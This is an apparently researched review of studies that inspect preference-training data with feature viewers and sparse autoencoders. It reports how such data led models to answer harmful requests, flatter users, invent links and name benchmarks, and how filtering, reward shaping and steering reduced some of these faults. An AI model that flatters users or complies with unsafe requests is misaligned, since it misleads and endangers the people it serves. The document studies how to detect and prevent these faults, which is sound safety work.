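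Filtering looks better than the researchers' summary suggests. They removed up to 5% of the pairs, choosing those in which the rejected answer was a much clearer refusal than the chosen one. All four models then gave fewer harmful answers than before preference training, though Llama only slightly fewer, and still answered more harmless requests. Filtering and reward shaping both kept most of the gains in general ability. Filtering might therefore suit developers who only want to undo the damage. Making a model refuse more than it originally did would require reward shaping, where a larger λ makes refusals more common.

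Steering worked poorly at first, when the researchers applied it while the model processed the chosen answers. The refusal direction then had less effect on the trained model, as if training had compensated for the steering. Steering on the rejected answers instead, where the data penalised refusals, cut the 70B model's harmful answers from 17.9% to 8.8% (the table gives this better result). Prompting for the unwanted behaviour did not consistently improve results, so the researchers left it out.

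The concept's name needs checking here too. The researchers found the "refusal" direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and that comparison would also give a direction for "harmful request". Pushing the model along this direction changed how often it refused, so the label was accurate enough for the purpose.

### Faults that survived the filter

Blocking the four narrow faults was much less successful. Each test used 100 prompts, and a lower figure is better in every row.

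| Fault | Before preference training | After | With the best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Fan fiction (score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise in physics answers (score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, which undid only about 15% of the increase. Praise in physics answers fell by a larger fraction of its increase, but with 100 prompts the change could have been due to chance.

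The benchmark and fan fiction results weaken the case for an inspection gate the most. In both cases, the researchers removed the group of examples that the search had identified, and the fault was slightly worse than with no intervention (28% instead of 25% for benchmarks, and 3.91 instead of 3.87 for fan fiction). The viewer had correctly predicted that the behaviour would increase, but it had not shown that those examples were the main cause.

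Bhalla and colleagues attribute the problem to entangled concepts. "Flattery about physics" combines a topic with a manner, and examples of either one elsewhere in the data can strengthen the combination. They also found much more fan fiction of a similar kind in the data from an earlier training stage. Preference training may only have amplified a habit the model already had, in which case screening preference data comes too late. Flattery in general seems to be a similar case. The model scored high on flattery tests before any preference training, and very strong reward shaping damaged its general ability without reducing flattery below that level.

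The same method worked well on a concept with clear boundaries. The researchers wanted more poetic language, but only in creative writing, so they had another model pick out about 6,400 pairs with creative answers and shaped the reward for those alone. The trained model did better on a creative writing test and no worse on the reasoning tests, and its other answers hardly changed. Developers can therefore use an approved concept selectively if they can say where it applies and have enough examples of it.

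GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of the feature groups, and Bhalla and colleagues checked these themselves by browsing the examples. They then presented some of the most interesting and egregious cases. They do not report how many hypotheses they read or how many turned out to be harmless or wrong, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. Their experiments also do not compare people who have the viewer with people who read a random sample of pairs. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would include, on average, one example of a fault that affects 0.1% of the data, so the viewer probably helps a great deal with rare faults. It might help much less with common ones, such as compliance with unsafe requests.

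### A list short enough to read

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe each dataset with only 32 features in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first released in October 2025. They represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other for each pair of answers to the same prompt, and train an SAE on the differences. About four features are active for a typical pair. An inspector can read all 32 features in a few minutes, but the list would probably omit faults as rare as those that Bhalla and colleagues found, since the published examples of features each occur in at least 4% of a dataset.

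The method separates how two answers differ from which differences people reward. It finds the differences, or features, from the answers alone, so developers can check what a dataset can measure before they pay anyone to label it. For example, if every answer about abortion is neutral, no number of votes will show whether people like neutrality. Once there are labels, a second calculation estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

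A language model describes each feature from five pairs that activate it strongly. Another model then applies the description to 300 new pairs, including some that activate the feature only weakly, and the researchers keep the description if that model's judgments correlate with the feature's activity. This test is fairer than one based on top examples, but with 300 pairs, a correlation as low as about 0.18 would be enough to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, and descriptions of about 20 of the 32 features passed.

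On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, the strongest preference was against refusals. A refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often voted for the toxic alternative. Movva and colleagues also ran an earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), on the same data. That method has a language model propose principles that would explain people's choices, and it did not turn up this preference.

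They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. It picked the safe answer in 46.2% of test cases, up from 8.9%. Random guessing would give 25%. Its other scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that they had found the right examples, though they tested only the reward model's choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on those choices.

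An inspector could also easily misread an accurate description. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. An inspector who saw only the description might blame hostility to environmentalism, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might learn to penalise the subject everywhere, so the concept is worth rejecting even though the annotators had good reasons for their votes.

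People could approve all 32 features and still not have reviewed everything a reward model learns from the dataset. When used to predict people's choices, the features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Reviewers can't reject the rest of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF, because it has no description.

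It is also unclear whose approval should count. In Community Alignment, annotators overall strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They suggest letting each user's choices adjust harmless features such as this one while keeping political features fixed to avoid echo chambers, though someone still has to decide which features are harmless.

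Movva and colleagues also compared the descriptions with human judgement. One of their two tests used the written explanations that some annotators had given for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The second figure suggests the model's standard for a match was fairly loose, but the gap is large and the method had no access to the explanations.

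In the other test, three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 of the features that best predicted people's choices. They judged whether each feature's description was clear and whether they would explore the concept further if they were studying the dataset. By majority vote, all 47 were clear and 41 were worth exploring. The project's researchers call this a basic "sniff test", which is fair. The raters judged the wording of the descriptions, and did not have to predict which answers a feature would respond to or decide whether a model should learn it. A clear but wrong description would have passed, and the list included no deliberately wrong ones to test whether the raters would notice.
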